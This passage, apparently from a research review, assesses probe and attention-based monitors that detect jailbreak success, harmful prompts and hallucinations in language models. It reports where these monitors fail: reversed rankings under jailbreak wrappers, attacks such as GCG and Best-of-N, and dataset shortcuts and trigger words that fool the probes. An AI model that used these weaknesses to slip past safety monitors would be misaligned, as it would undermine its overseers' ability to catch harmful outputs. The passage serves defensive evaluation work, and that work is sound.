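The attention values do contain information about which attacks will succeed. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same features with Y as the label. They tested it on goals absent from its training data and repeated this 25 times with different splits. On wrapped harmful prompts, outcome AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.930. When they shuffled the labels, it was 0.497. If this classifier had blocked as many prompts as the 5 per cent filter did, about 4 of the 65 prompts let through (6.2 per cent) would have led to harmful answers.

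When the researchers left one wrapper out of the training data and tested on it, AUROC was 0.875, which suggests much better transfer than Kirch and colleagues found. But Kirch's attacks vary far more than these five wrappers, which are all short pieces of ordinary English placed around the same 100 goals. The result therefore does not imply good transfer to a new kind of attack.

The third test used 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, which are more varied and have no plain counterparts. Of these, 133 succeeded. A classifier trained and tested within this set had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.651 for the best predictor based only on word frequencies. This difference is modest, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.139. The original score, trained on intent, had an outcome AUROC of 0.359 on these prompts, which is a weaker form of the same reversal.

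Li and colleagues later showed that a simpler method, a linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token, can also predict outcomes. They used the verdicts of several judges as labels and kept repeated requests on the same side of the data split. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC was 0.983 over all requests and 0.973 among harmful ones. Over all requests, it was 0.889 for Qwen3-8B, 0.899 for Mistral-7B and 0.938 for Gemma-3-12B. The prompts varied in whether a request looked like part of an evaluation or a casual conversation, but they did not use jailbreak wrappers, so the task may have been easier. Near-duplicate requests could also still have appeared on both sides of the split.

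In an earlier experiment in the same paper, probes trained to recognise harmful requests also predicted unsafe answers, with an average AUROC of 0.83 across the four models. This is compatible with the reversal because the test mixed harmful and harmless requests, so a probe could score well by recognising the harmless ones, even if it ranked the harmful ones in the wrong order. A reversal could go unnoticed in any study that reports a single outcome AUROC over such a mix.

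### Other models, attacks and judges

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed a score from each model's attention and compared every score with every model's outcomes on the same 100 wrapped harmful prompts. The table gives the AUROCs for predicting those outcomes.

| Score computed from | Llama's answers (27 successes) | Mistral's answers (70 successes) | Qwen's answers (10 successes) |
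|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.220 | 0.491 | 0.163 |
| Mistral | 0.292 | 0.470 | 0.190 |
| Qwen | 0.172 | 0.386 | 0.078 |

The six intervals for Llama's and Qwen's answers lie entirely below 0.5, while the three for Mistral's include 0.5. Mistral already complied with most of the plain requests, so wrapping made little difference overall, turning 14 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures. The researchers therefore regard Mistral as uninformative about attacks that succeed because of a wrapper. That is reasonable, but the result still limits the general claim. With 70 successes and 30 failures, the Mistral test has more pairs to compare than the Llama test, yet Mistral's own score barely predicts which prompts it will answer. The reversal may occur only in models that refuse most harmful requests.

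Scores from Mistral and Qwen were also inversely related to Llama's outcomes, and the relationship was slightly stronger for Qwen's scores than for Llama's own. Whatever causes this reversal, a detector can show it without access to the attacked model's internal states.

The researchers then tried seven published attack methods on Llama. With Llama Guard as the judge, outcome AUROC ranged from 0.19 for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request, to about 0.48 for two other methods. For Best-of-N, which keeps altering a prompt until a version works, it was 0.35 with Llama Guard and 0.54 with Qwen3-14B. Of the 14 results across both judges, six had intervals entirely below chance and none had an interval entirely above it.

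With the nine in the table, this makes 23 results, but they are far from independent because they share a pool of 200 goals, and an unusually easy or hard goal affects many of them at once. Luo and colleagues estimate that the 23 results carry about as much information as 2.5 independent ones. The pooled outcome AUROC for these results, which accounts for this dependence, is 0.313, with an interval of 0.212 to 0.422. The main result for Llama is based on 27 successes and the one for Qwen on 10.

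Automated judges assigned all these labels, and no person checked them. Qwen3 counted only 14 of Llama's wrapped answers as harmful, all of them among the 27 that Llama Guard counted. The outcome AUROC was 0.220 with either judge, so a peculiarity of one judge is unlikely to have produced the reversal. The choice of judge made more difference to the classifier trained on outcomes, whose AUROC fell from 0.930 with Llama Guard's labels to 0.883 with Qwen3's.

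The three judges agreed less on the seven stronger attacks, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.21 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The third judge, a Gemma model applying a published scoring guide, counted about 30 per cent of word-for-word refusals as successes. The researchers left its labels out of their statistical conclusions.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains that such labels are hard to get right because an answer can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful, and a harmful answer can be written in neutral language. Nguyen and colleagues add that a judge whose error rates differ between attack methods can change which attack appears most successful. They also point out that disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is wrong, since the judges may be applying different definitions. Agreement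 between Llama Guard and Qwen3 doesn't show that they are right either, because they could share the same errors. A blind human review of the 100 wrapped answers would be a small job and would settle more than adding another automated judge.

### A possible explanation

Luo and colleagues suggest that a wrapper weakens the features a harmfulness score relies on and, separately, changes the processes that determine whether the model complies. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiments don't identify a single causal pathway.

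Other work on model internals is broadly compatible with this. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) found that the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests stays strong at the request but weakens where the answer begins. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found that successful attacks suppress some attention heads while other heads continue to respond to harm. But the earlier *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that the size of the drop in a harmfulness signal did not clearly match how well an attack worked.

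Two results from the matched prompts also suggest that weakened features are not the whole explanation. First, the reversal also appears in the plain requests, which have no wrapper, although only five of them succeeded. Second, the amount by which a wrapper lowered a prompt's score predicted success poorly. Among the 95 goals that had failed as plain requests, it predicted the 23 new successes with an AUROC of 0.421. The score after wrapping predicted them better, with an AUROC of 0.254, where a lower value means a stronger reversal.

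Part of the answer may be that some requests are less obviously harmful than others. Such a request would get a lower harmfulness score and would also be more likely to get an answer, with or without a wrapper. This would fit the finding that lower scores from one model go with more successful attacks on another. It is probably not the full explanation, because a low score on the wrapped prompt still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the plain prompt's score, its outcome and the type of wrapper.

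Across the 1,024 attention heads in Llama, heads that ranked intent better also tended to reverse outcomes more strongly, with a correlation of about −0.85. Luo and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that separate heads handle harmfulness and compliance, because most of the pattern would arise without specialised heads. When they simulated a case in which success depended only on the overall score, the average correlation was still −0.71.

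### When the prompts change

The score may also stop working for the task it was trained on. Luo and colleagues tested how well a version that reads all the attention heads recognised harmful intent in new kinds of prompt. This time they used H as the label throughout, and they applied every rewriting, translation or encoding to both harmful and harmless prompts. In the table, "calibration error" means expected calibration error, and the last column uses a threshold refitted on labelled examples of the new prompts.

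| Test prompts | Intent AUROC | Calibration error | F1, original threshold | F1, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, as in training | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Translated and back into English | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

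The researchers conclude that calibration and thresholds fail before ranking does. On WildJailbreak, for example, calibration error grew eightfold while AUROC remained at 0.850. A poorly calibrated score can still sort prompts for review, but an operator should check the old threshold before continuing to use it.

When the researchers weighted both classes equally in every dataset, however, the best threshold for BeaverTails gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, only slightly lower than the 0.796 from the best possible threshold. The loss is easier to see when the operator fixes the rate of false alarms. A threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts flagged only 0.2 per cent of those in WildJailbreak and caught 3 per cent of the harmful ones, while a threshold suited to WildJailbreak would have caught 25 per cent.

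A probe can also block harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a hidden-state probe that separated a benchmark's harmful prompts from its harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933. With its threshold set to block 1 per cent of general instructions, the probe blocked 26 per cent of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

Recalibrating the score in advance helped only in some cases. Luo and colleagues fitted a correction curve on BeaverTails, which cut the calibration error from 0.045 to 0.009 on that dataset and from 0.366 to 0.146 on WildJailbreak. But the same curve raised the error from 0.041 to 0.171 on prompts translated out of English and back, where the uncorrected score had been well calibrated.

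The ranking's accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the prompts. Logistic regression and another linear method matched the decision trees on BeaverTails, with AUROCs near 0.98. Across WildJailbreak and the rewritten and translated sets, the linear methods averaged 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the trees. Their ranking itself had therefore largely failed on prompts whose meaning had not changed. These averages include a Japanese set on which even the trees reversed the order, with an AUROC of 0.228. The researchers attribute this reversal to a translation system that gave many prompts similar wording.

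Encoding both harmful and harmless prompts removed the ranking completely, in Llama and in four other models. In a more common test design, which encodes only the harmful prompts and leaves the harmless ones in plain English, the score appeared to work, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. But a simple measure of how evenly a prompt uses different characters, which involves no language model, separated the same two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997.

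## Checks against text-only baselines and new datasets

A probe with a high AUROC may have learned only a superficial difference in the text, as in the test that encoded only the harmful prompts. To find out whether a score depends on the model's internals, researchers compare it with a text-only baseline or test the probe on a dataset that other people collected in a different way. Both checks have cast doubt on many published results, although the audits also have errors and gaps.

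### Datasets that supply the answers

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 ways of detecting hallucinations on six datasets. It tested all 22 on a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on eleven other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the methods are supervised and learn from answers labelled as correct or hallucinated. Others are label-free and compute a score from, for example, how widely the hidden states are spread.

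Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that in four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so the model under study writes neither. HaluEval and TruthfulQA supply the answers, while the researchers describe those in HaluBench and RAGTruth as freely generated. To measure how much the wording reveals about whether an answer is hallucinated, they used a similarity score based on the words shared by the hallucinated and reference answers, with more weight on rare words. The table gives AUROCs for this score and for some of the detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is the researchers' own supervised probe, which uses differences between the hidden states of four layers.

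| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, no language model | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
| DRIFT (supervised) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA (supervised, one layer) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Variance over ten sampled answers (supervised) | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| HaloScope (label-free) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
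| SelfCheckGPT (label-free, ten samples) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The word score's 0.98 on HaluEval is less damaging than it looks, because the score uses the reference answer, which no detector has in normal use. A classifier trained only on the answers' text would be a fairer baseline. Fifteen of the 22 methods, including SAPLMA, scored only 0.43 to 0.58 on HaluEval, so most did not benefit from the shortcut.

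A second run, in which the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, provides better evidence. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The tables are inconsistent here too, since another gives 0.64 rather than 0.96 for DRIFT trained and tested on the original HaluEval.

On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both reached about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over all twelve models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that these probes detect a real internal signal and that label-free methods are near chance, but label-free methods ranged from 0.31 to 0.68, and several scored 0.67. The paper's text puts word similarity at about 0.50 on freely generated answers, but its table gives 0.77 for HaluBench, so the probes' lead over word similarity there is about 0.14, not 0.41. The best single method did as well on HaluBench with 20 labelled answers as with the full training set. Twenty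 answers are enough only if the two groups differ in some simple way, which could be style.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table lists a method called PRISM at 0.39 and the variance method at 0.78. If the 0.78 is correct, the claim that no method works on RAGTruth is wrong.

### A rule that never reads the answer

RAGTruth has a different shortcut, the type of task. Its answers come from question answering, news summarisation and data-to-text, which here means describing a business from structured data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that models hallucinate much more often on data-to-text. Annotators found unsupported content in 86 per cent of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers, 52 per cent of its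 answers to questions and 46 per cent of its summaries.

Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. To see how well it does with these rates, suppose there are 100 answers from each task:

| | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (data-to-text) | 86 | 14 |
| Not flagged (questions and summaries) | 98 | 102 |

The 184 hallucinated and 116 correct answers make 21,344 pairs. The rule puts 86 × 102 = 8,772 of them in the right order and 98 × 14 = 1,372 in the wrong order. In the other 11,200 pairs both answers get the same score, and each of these ties counts as half:

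AUROC = (8,772 + 5,600) / 21,344 = 0.67

The reported figure is slightly higher, at 0.71, because data-to-text stands out more in the test set, where the rates were 82, 35 and 34 per cent. On the same answers, SAPLMA scored 0.70 and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.71. ReDeEP, then the leading method, combines how much the model attends to the source with how strongly its feed-forward networks change its predictions. Its two versions scored 0.73 and 0.75. On answers from Llama-2-13B, the rule scored 0.81 and the detectors scored 0.80 to 0.82.

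Two other results make it likely that the detectors benefit from the same difference, although equal scores don't prove that they follow the rule. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified data-to-text prompts perfectly, so this information is easy to find in the hidden states. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested the token-based version of ReDeEP on one task at a time, its AUROC was 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text, compared with 0.73 on all three together.

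The shortcut matters less for the Grounding Probes, which read finished answers with a separate model. With the 14-billion-parameter reader, the AUROC was 0.894 on the whole test set and averaged 0.859 over the three tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues also compared the probes on the same answers with LettuceDetect, a text encoder trained on RAGTruth's annotations to mark unsupported passages. This text-only baseline is demanding because, unlike a word-similarity score, it has learned what annotators look for.

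| Task | LettuceDetect (text only) | Grounding Probe, 14B reader |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 0.897 | 0.880 |
| Questions | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Summaries | 0.746 | 0.838 |
| All together | 0.864 | 0.894 |

The larger model's hidden states help mainly with summaries, where an unsupported claim is often a fluent paraphrase that shares many words with the source. On the other two tasks, the 396-million-parameter text encoder does about as well. Averaging the two detectors' scores raised the overall AUROC to 0.924, so they make partly different mistakes.

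### Why the audits disagree about RAGTruth

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained linear probes within each task. On Llama-2-7B, the probes scored 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on data-to-text and 0.64 on summaries. These scores are modest, but the shortcut can't explain them, because the task is constant. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's supervised probes, by contrast, scored 0.46 and 0.47 on the same dataset.

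One difference between the studies is which model wrote the text. Dubanowska and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B, one of the six models whose answers make up RAGTruth, so their probes read the hidden states of the model that had written the answers. *PARALLAX* used Llama-3.3-70B, which is not one of the six and so processed text written by other models. This difference does not seem enough to explain the missing signal, because the Grounding Probes also read other models' answers and scored 0.77 to 0.88 within tasks.

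The amount of training data is a more likely cause:

| | Dubanowska and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model read by the probe | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.3-70B | four models, 3B to 14B |
| Did that model write the answers? | yes | no | no |
| Training answers | about 2,500 available | 400 | 15,090 |
| Numbers given to the probe | 4,096 | 8,192 (SAPLMA) or 49,164 (DRIFT) | 512 |
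| AUROC | 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks | 0.46 to 0.47 overall | 0.77 to 0.88 within tasks |

These probes may have fitted noise in the training set, since they had up to 49,164 inputs and only 400 examples. Rathmayr and colleagues had to correct this problem even with 15,090 examples. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own curves for RAGTruth vary widely between random samples at every training size.

It is still odd that their probes didn't pick up the data-to-text shortcut, which alone would have scored about 0.7. They list RAGTruth's subject as news and question answering, so they may have left data-to-text out. If they included it, a score of 0.47 would suggest a fault in the experiment rather than an absence of signal. Either way, the results don't establish that internal signals fail on RAGTruth.

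The within-task scores of Dubanowska and colleagues may also be somewhat too high. When they used the layer that worked best on the whole dataset, linear probes trained and tested on the same task scored 0.57 on questions, 0.56 on data-to-text and 0.60 on summaries.

### From one hallucination dataset to another

A stricter check is to train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. Dubanowska and colleagues took detectors trained on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama-2-7B answered the questions, and Llama-3-70B judged the answers against human ones. All five detectors were close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55. A linear probe trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.69, so there was a detectable signal. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth worked no better.

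For some of the detectors, this result may partly reflect a bad threshold. The linear probe's reported AUROC nearly equals its recall in most of the tables, as happens when AUROC is computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Such an AUROC falls to 0.5 whenever a probe flags everything or nothing, even if its scores rank the answers well. SAPLMA flagged every SQuAD answer, yet its AUROC was 0.55 rather than 0.5, so that figure must come from its scores, and its ranking had largely failed. ReDeEP's AUROC was also near chance, at 0.52.

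Hussain and Kantarcioglu used DRIFT to test transfer between all six of their datasets. Training on HaluEval gave an AUROC of 0.73 on HaluBench but 0.51 on RAGTruth, and training on RAGTruth gave 0.31 on HaluBench, which means the ranking was reversed. They conclude that probes transfer between datasets of the same type. But their best example, from HaluEval to HaluBench, goes from supplied answers to what they call free generation. Transfer between their two freely generated datasets failed in both directions.

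Similar doubts arose soon after the first probes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested SAPLMA on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France" in place of "Paris is the capital of France". A truth detector should reverse its classification when a statement is negated, but Dubanowska and colleagues recount that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance. In its training data, a feature such as "true and contains no negation" fitted the labels as well as truth did, so training did not favor a classifier that tracked truth over one that tracked that feature.

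### Harmful prompts and familiar phrasing

Datasets of harmful prompts offer similar shortcuts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last-layer hidden states of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on at most 500 harmless prompts from one dataset and at most 500 harmful prompts from another. Each probe was more than 98 per cent accurate on other prompts from the same two datasets.

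The researchers then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. Each contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy on a harmful set is the share of prompts the probe flags. The table gives the share flagged for three of the models. The harmless training prompts always came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
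|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

As a text-only baseline, Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from single words or short phrases. On the original pairs of datasets, their accuracy was 84 to 100 per cent, and usually above 95 per cent. The comparison covers only prompts like the training data. It shows that the words alone are almost enough to tell the two datasets in a pair apart, but not that the probes rely on those words.

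In a second, more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to make their content harmless while keeping the phrasing, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. Probes on three of the models recognised only 8 to 37 per cent of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content in a different style, they recognised 83 to 100 per cent. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

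Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. Their tests with rewritten prompts are good evidence that phrasing strongly affects these probes. The effect may be larger than in normal use, because the rewritten prompts came from the same harmful sets as the training data. A rewrite can share all but one word with a prompt the probe was trained on.

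Other probes on these models may not fail in this way. When a probe learns from just one harmless and one harmful set, any difference between the two sets predicts the label, so the probe may learn to detect question marks or sentence length instead of harmfulness. The models themselves can tell the prompts apart. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100 per cent of each set.

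### How much of the collapse is threshold error

Accuracy at a fixed threshold can also exaggerate the failure. Gemma-3-27B's probe flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and 10.2 per cent of the Dolly prompts. If all the HarmBench prompts scored just below the threshold but above the unflagged Dolly prompts, the AUROC between the two sets would be 0.90. If they all scored below every Dolly prompt, the accuracy would be the same but the AUROC would be 0.

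A misplaced threshold can't be the whole explanation, though. If the ranking were good, the probe would flag a larger share of harmful prompts than of harmless ones even with the threshold too high. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, it flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts, so the ranking must be poor at least among the highest-scoring prompts. One possible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions and Alpaca mostly instructions, so a probe trained on this pair may learn to flag questions. Questions are common in Dolly, while most HarmBench prompts are commands.

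### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, repeated the test with much more varied training data. The 105,000 prompts come from 18 datasets and include jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, ordinary questions and office emails. Fomin merged two of the datasets, which left 17, then trained a linear probe on 16 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The usual cross-validation instead mixes all the datasets and holds out random prompts.

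| Model | AUROC, random prompts held out | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop is much smaller than the accuracies in *False Sense of Security* would suggest. Part of it may come from how Fomin pooled the results. The second column ranks scores from 17 separately trained probes together, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

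The averages also combine very different results across datasets. With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probes caught 98.9 per cent of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, and 90.8 per cent of AdvBench, but only 42.8 per cent of HarmBench. The probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. Detection also depended on which token was read. When Fomin used Llama's last prompt token instead of the end of the user's message, detection rose from 43 to 65 per cent on HarmBench and fell from 71 to 29 per cent on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails.

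David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, also held out whole datasets, but they measured ranking, comparing the scores of each dataset's harmful prompts with those of a shared pool of harmless ones. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench. The two studies used different collections of data, so the comparison is loose, but this AUROC suggests that many of the HarmBench prompts missed at the 0.5 threshold still scored above most harmless prompts.

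### Whether dataset shortcuts cause the gap

In Fomin's collection, 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the source of a prompt is often enough to get the label right. A classifier trained on the same hidden states identified the source dataset correctly 89 per cent of the time. The gap also appears on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, where accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training.

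To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin trained a classifier on the features of a sparse autoencoder and measured how much each feature's weight depends on any one dataset:

r = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 0.8 with all the data and 0.04 after one dataset is removed, r is at most 0.05, so the feature's usefulness comes almost entirely from that dataset. Fomin counted features with r below 0.5 as shortcuts and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 among the top 50 for Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share of the features counted as shortcuts rises from 14 to 56 per cent as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

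Removing the 14 Llama features lowered pooled AUROC by only 0.001. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap, since other features can carry the same information. Removing the 16 directions that best identify the source dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 on InjecAgent when the source-identifying directions were removed, which suggests that some of them also help to recognise attacks. Six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

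Fomin compared the probes with several ready-made text classifiers but not with one trained on the same 16 datasets. The experiment therefore measures how well the probes transfer, but not how closely a text-only classifier trained on the same data could match them.

### Broader training data

More varied training data seems to help. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probes caught 91 per cent of AdvBench and 43 per cent of HarmBench. The probes Wang and colleagues trained on a single pair of datasets caught 15 to 42 per cent of AdvBench and 8 to 29 per cent of HarmBench. But much of the benefit may come from training on a similar dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist largely of direct harmful requests, and when Fomin left both out of the training data at once, the share caught across the two fell from 71 to 45 per cent.

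Hallucination detectors show the same dependence on relevant examples. Rathmayr and colleagues trained some of their probes on up to 428,619 answers to general questions, without any source text, and labelled each answer by its overlap with the correct one. On RAGTruth, these probes scored 0.64 to 0.72, while probes trained on 15,090 RAGTruth answers with human labels scored 0.88 to 0.89. The two sets of probes also differed in other ways, and a closer comparison reduced the lead of the RAGTruth-trained probes to between 0.08 and 0.21.

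David and Fomin improved transfer by changing the prompt instead of the training data. After the user's message, they added a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it does not affect the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91, and the average over nine held-out datasets by 0.038. An instruction to sort the input into meaningless classes A and B gave almost the same average gain, 0.036, so the gain does not depend on naming the classes "malicious" and "benign". On Qwen3.5-9B, which already ranked the prompts well, the gains were only about 0.01.

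### Normalising scores across domains

A detector can also fail on data that mixes subjects, because its typical score differs between them. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2026) studied label-free scores based on the shape of the hidden states, such as how diffuse they are. They used simple questions about multiplication, historical dates and how often a word appears in a list, and created wrong answers by changing the correct ones. The scores differed more between subjects than between correct and wrong answers.

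Suppose that correct answers score 2.0 in mathematics and 5.0 in history, and wrong answers score 2.4 and 5.4. Within each subject, every wrong answer scores higher than every correct one, so the ranking is perfect. When the subjects are mixed, a wrong mathematics answer (2.4) scores lower than a correct history answer (5.0). This misorders one of the four kinds of pair that match a wrong answer with a correct one, and if all four are equally common, AUROC is 0.75.

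The remedy is to compare each answer's score with the scores of altered copies. For "4 × 3 = 12", the copies might give 13, 9 and 15. In the example, these wrong copies would average 2.4, and the correct answer scores 0.4 lower. A wrong answer such as 11 scores about the same as its copies, because nearly all of them are wrong too. The same differences appear in history, so answers from both subjects can share one scale without subject labels. Yeats and colleagues report that this normalisation raised AUROC on the mixed data by more than 0.34 over the best score without it.

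That gain comes from answers written to a fixed template, in which a single number determines whether the answer is right. Changing a number is easy, but there is no obvious set of similar but wrong versions of a paragraph about a person's life, and the model has to process every copy. Correcting for the domain also may not always raise AUROC. It helps when score levels differ between subjects for reasons unrelated to errors. On RAGTruth, error rates differ between tasks, so putting every task on the same scale would remove part of what raises the detectors' AUROC.

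## Interventions that show what the signals track

A probe can predict an outcome from a feature that has no effect on it. For example, a probe trained to predict refusals may have learned to detect questions, but phrasing a request as a question does not make a model refuse. To test whether a signal affects the output, researchers intervene by changing only one internal component while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

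*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes a typical test on neurons (individual units in a model's feed-forward networks) that tend to be active when the model invents part of a citation. If these neurons help cause the errors, weakening them should produce fewer invented details and strengthening them should produce more. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons should have neither effect. Without that control, a change in the output might only show that damaging a model alters its behaviour.

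If adding a signal to a model's internal state while it processes a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, the signal is sufficient for refusal in that setting. Showing that refusal depends on the signal requires removing it while the model processes a harmful prompt.

### The three steps of factual recall

Earlier research identified three steps in how models recall facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". In the early layers, the model adds information about Obama to the hidden states of his name. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "of". The upper layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence and produce "Honolulu".

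The same steps can produce a wrong answer. Obama worked in Chicago for years and many texts mention the two together, so a model may answer "Chicago" when asked where he was born. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", because a city name fits the sentence. Both answers are hallucinations, but only the first draws on something the model has learned about the person. Cheang and colleagues call the first kind associated and the second unassociated. Their example of a true sentence, meant to contrast with the false birthplace, is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there but studied elsewhere, so this example is also an associated error.

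### Blocking attention to the subject

To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues used Wikidata to build 12,293 queries about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of them correctly, and Mistral-7B answered 3,354 correctly.

For each query, the researchers blocked attention from the person's name and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

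JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of p · log₂(p / m) over all possible tokens. The divergence ranges from 0, which means no change, to 1. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 and one other city 0.2. If blocking attention swaps these probabilities, the divergence is 0.28. If it only changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.01, so the answer hardly depended on the name.

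A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral made 1,284 and 7,655. Many correct answers probably fall below that average too, so some "unassociated" errors may depend on the name as much as those correct answers do.

Cheang and colleagues defined the groups by blocking attention, so associated errors were bound to rely on attention about as much as correct answers did. They therefore also corrupted the hidden states of the name and, separately, of the last token. Both changes affected associated errors about as much as correct answers, and unassociated errors less. Cheang and colleagues regard these as independent checks, but corrupting the name's hidden states is only partly independent of the attention test, because information about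 the name can reach the last token only through attention.

The subjects' popularity provides a more independent check because it is not derived from the model. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94 per cent of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1 per cent were associated errors. For those with the most page views, the shares were 34 and 14 per cent. This fits the explanation, since a model must have learned something about a person before it can make an associated error.

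### Which errors a probe can detect

Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. The table gives the AUROCs on new answers.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
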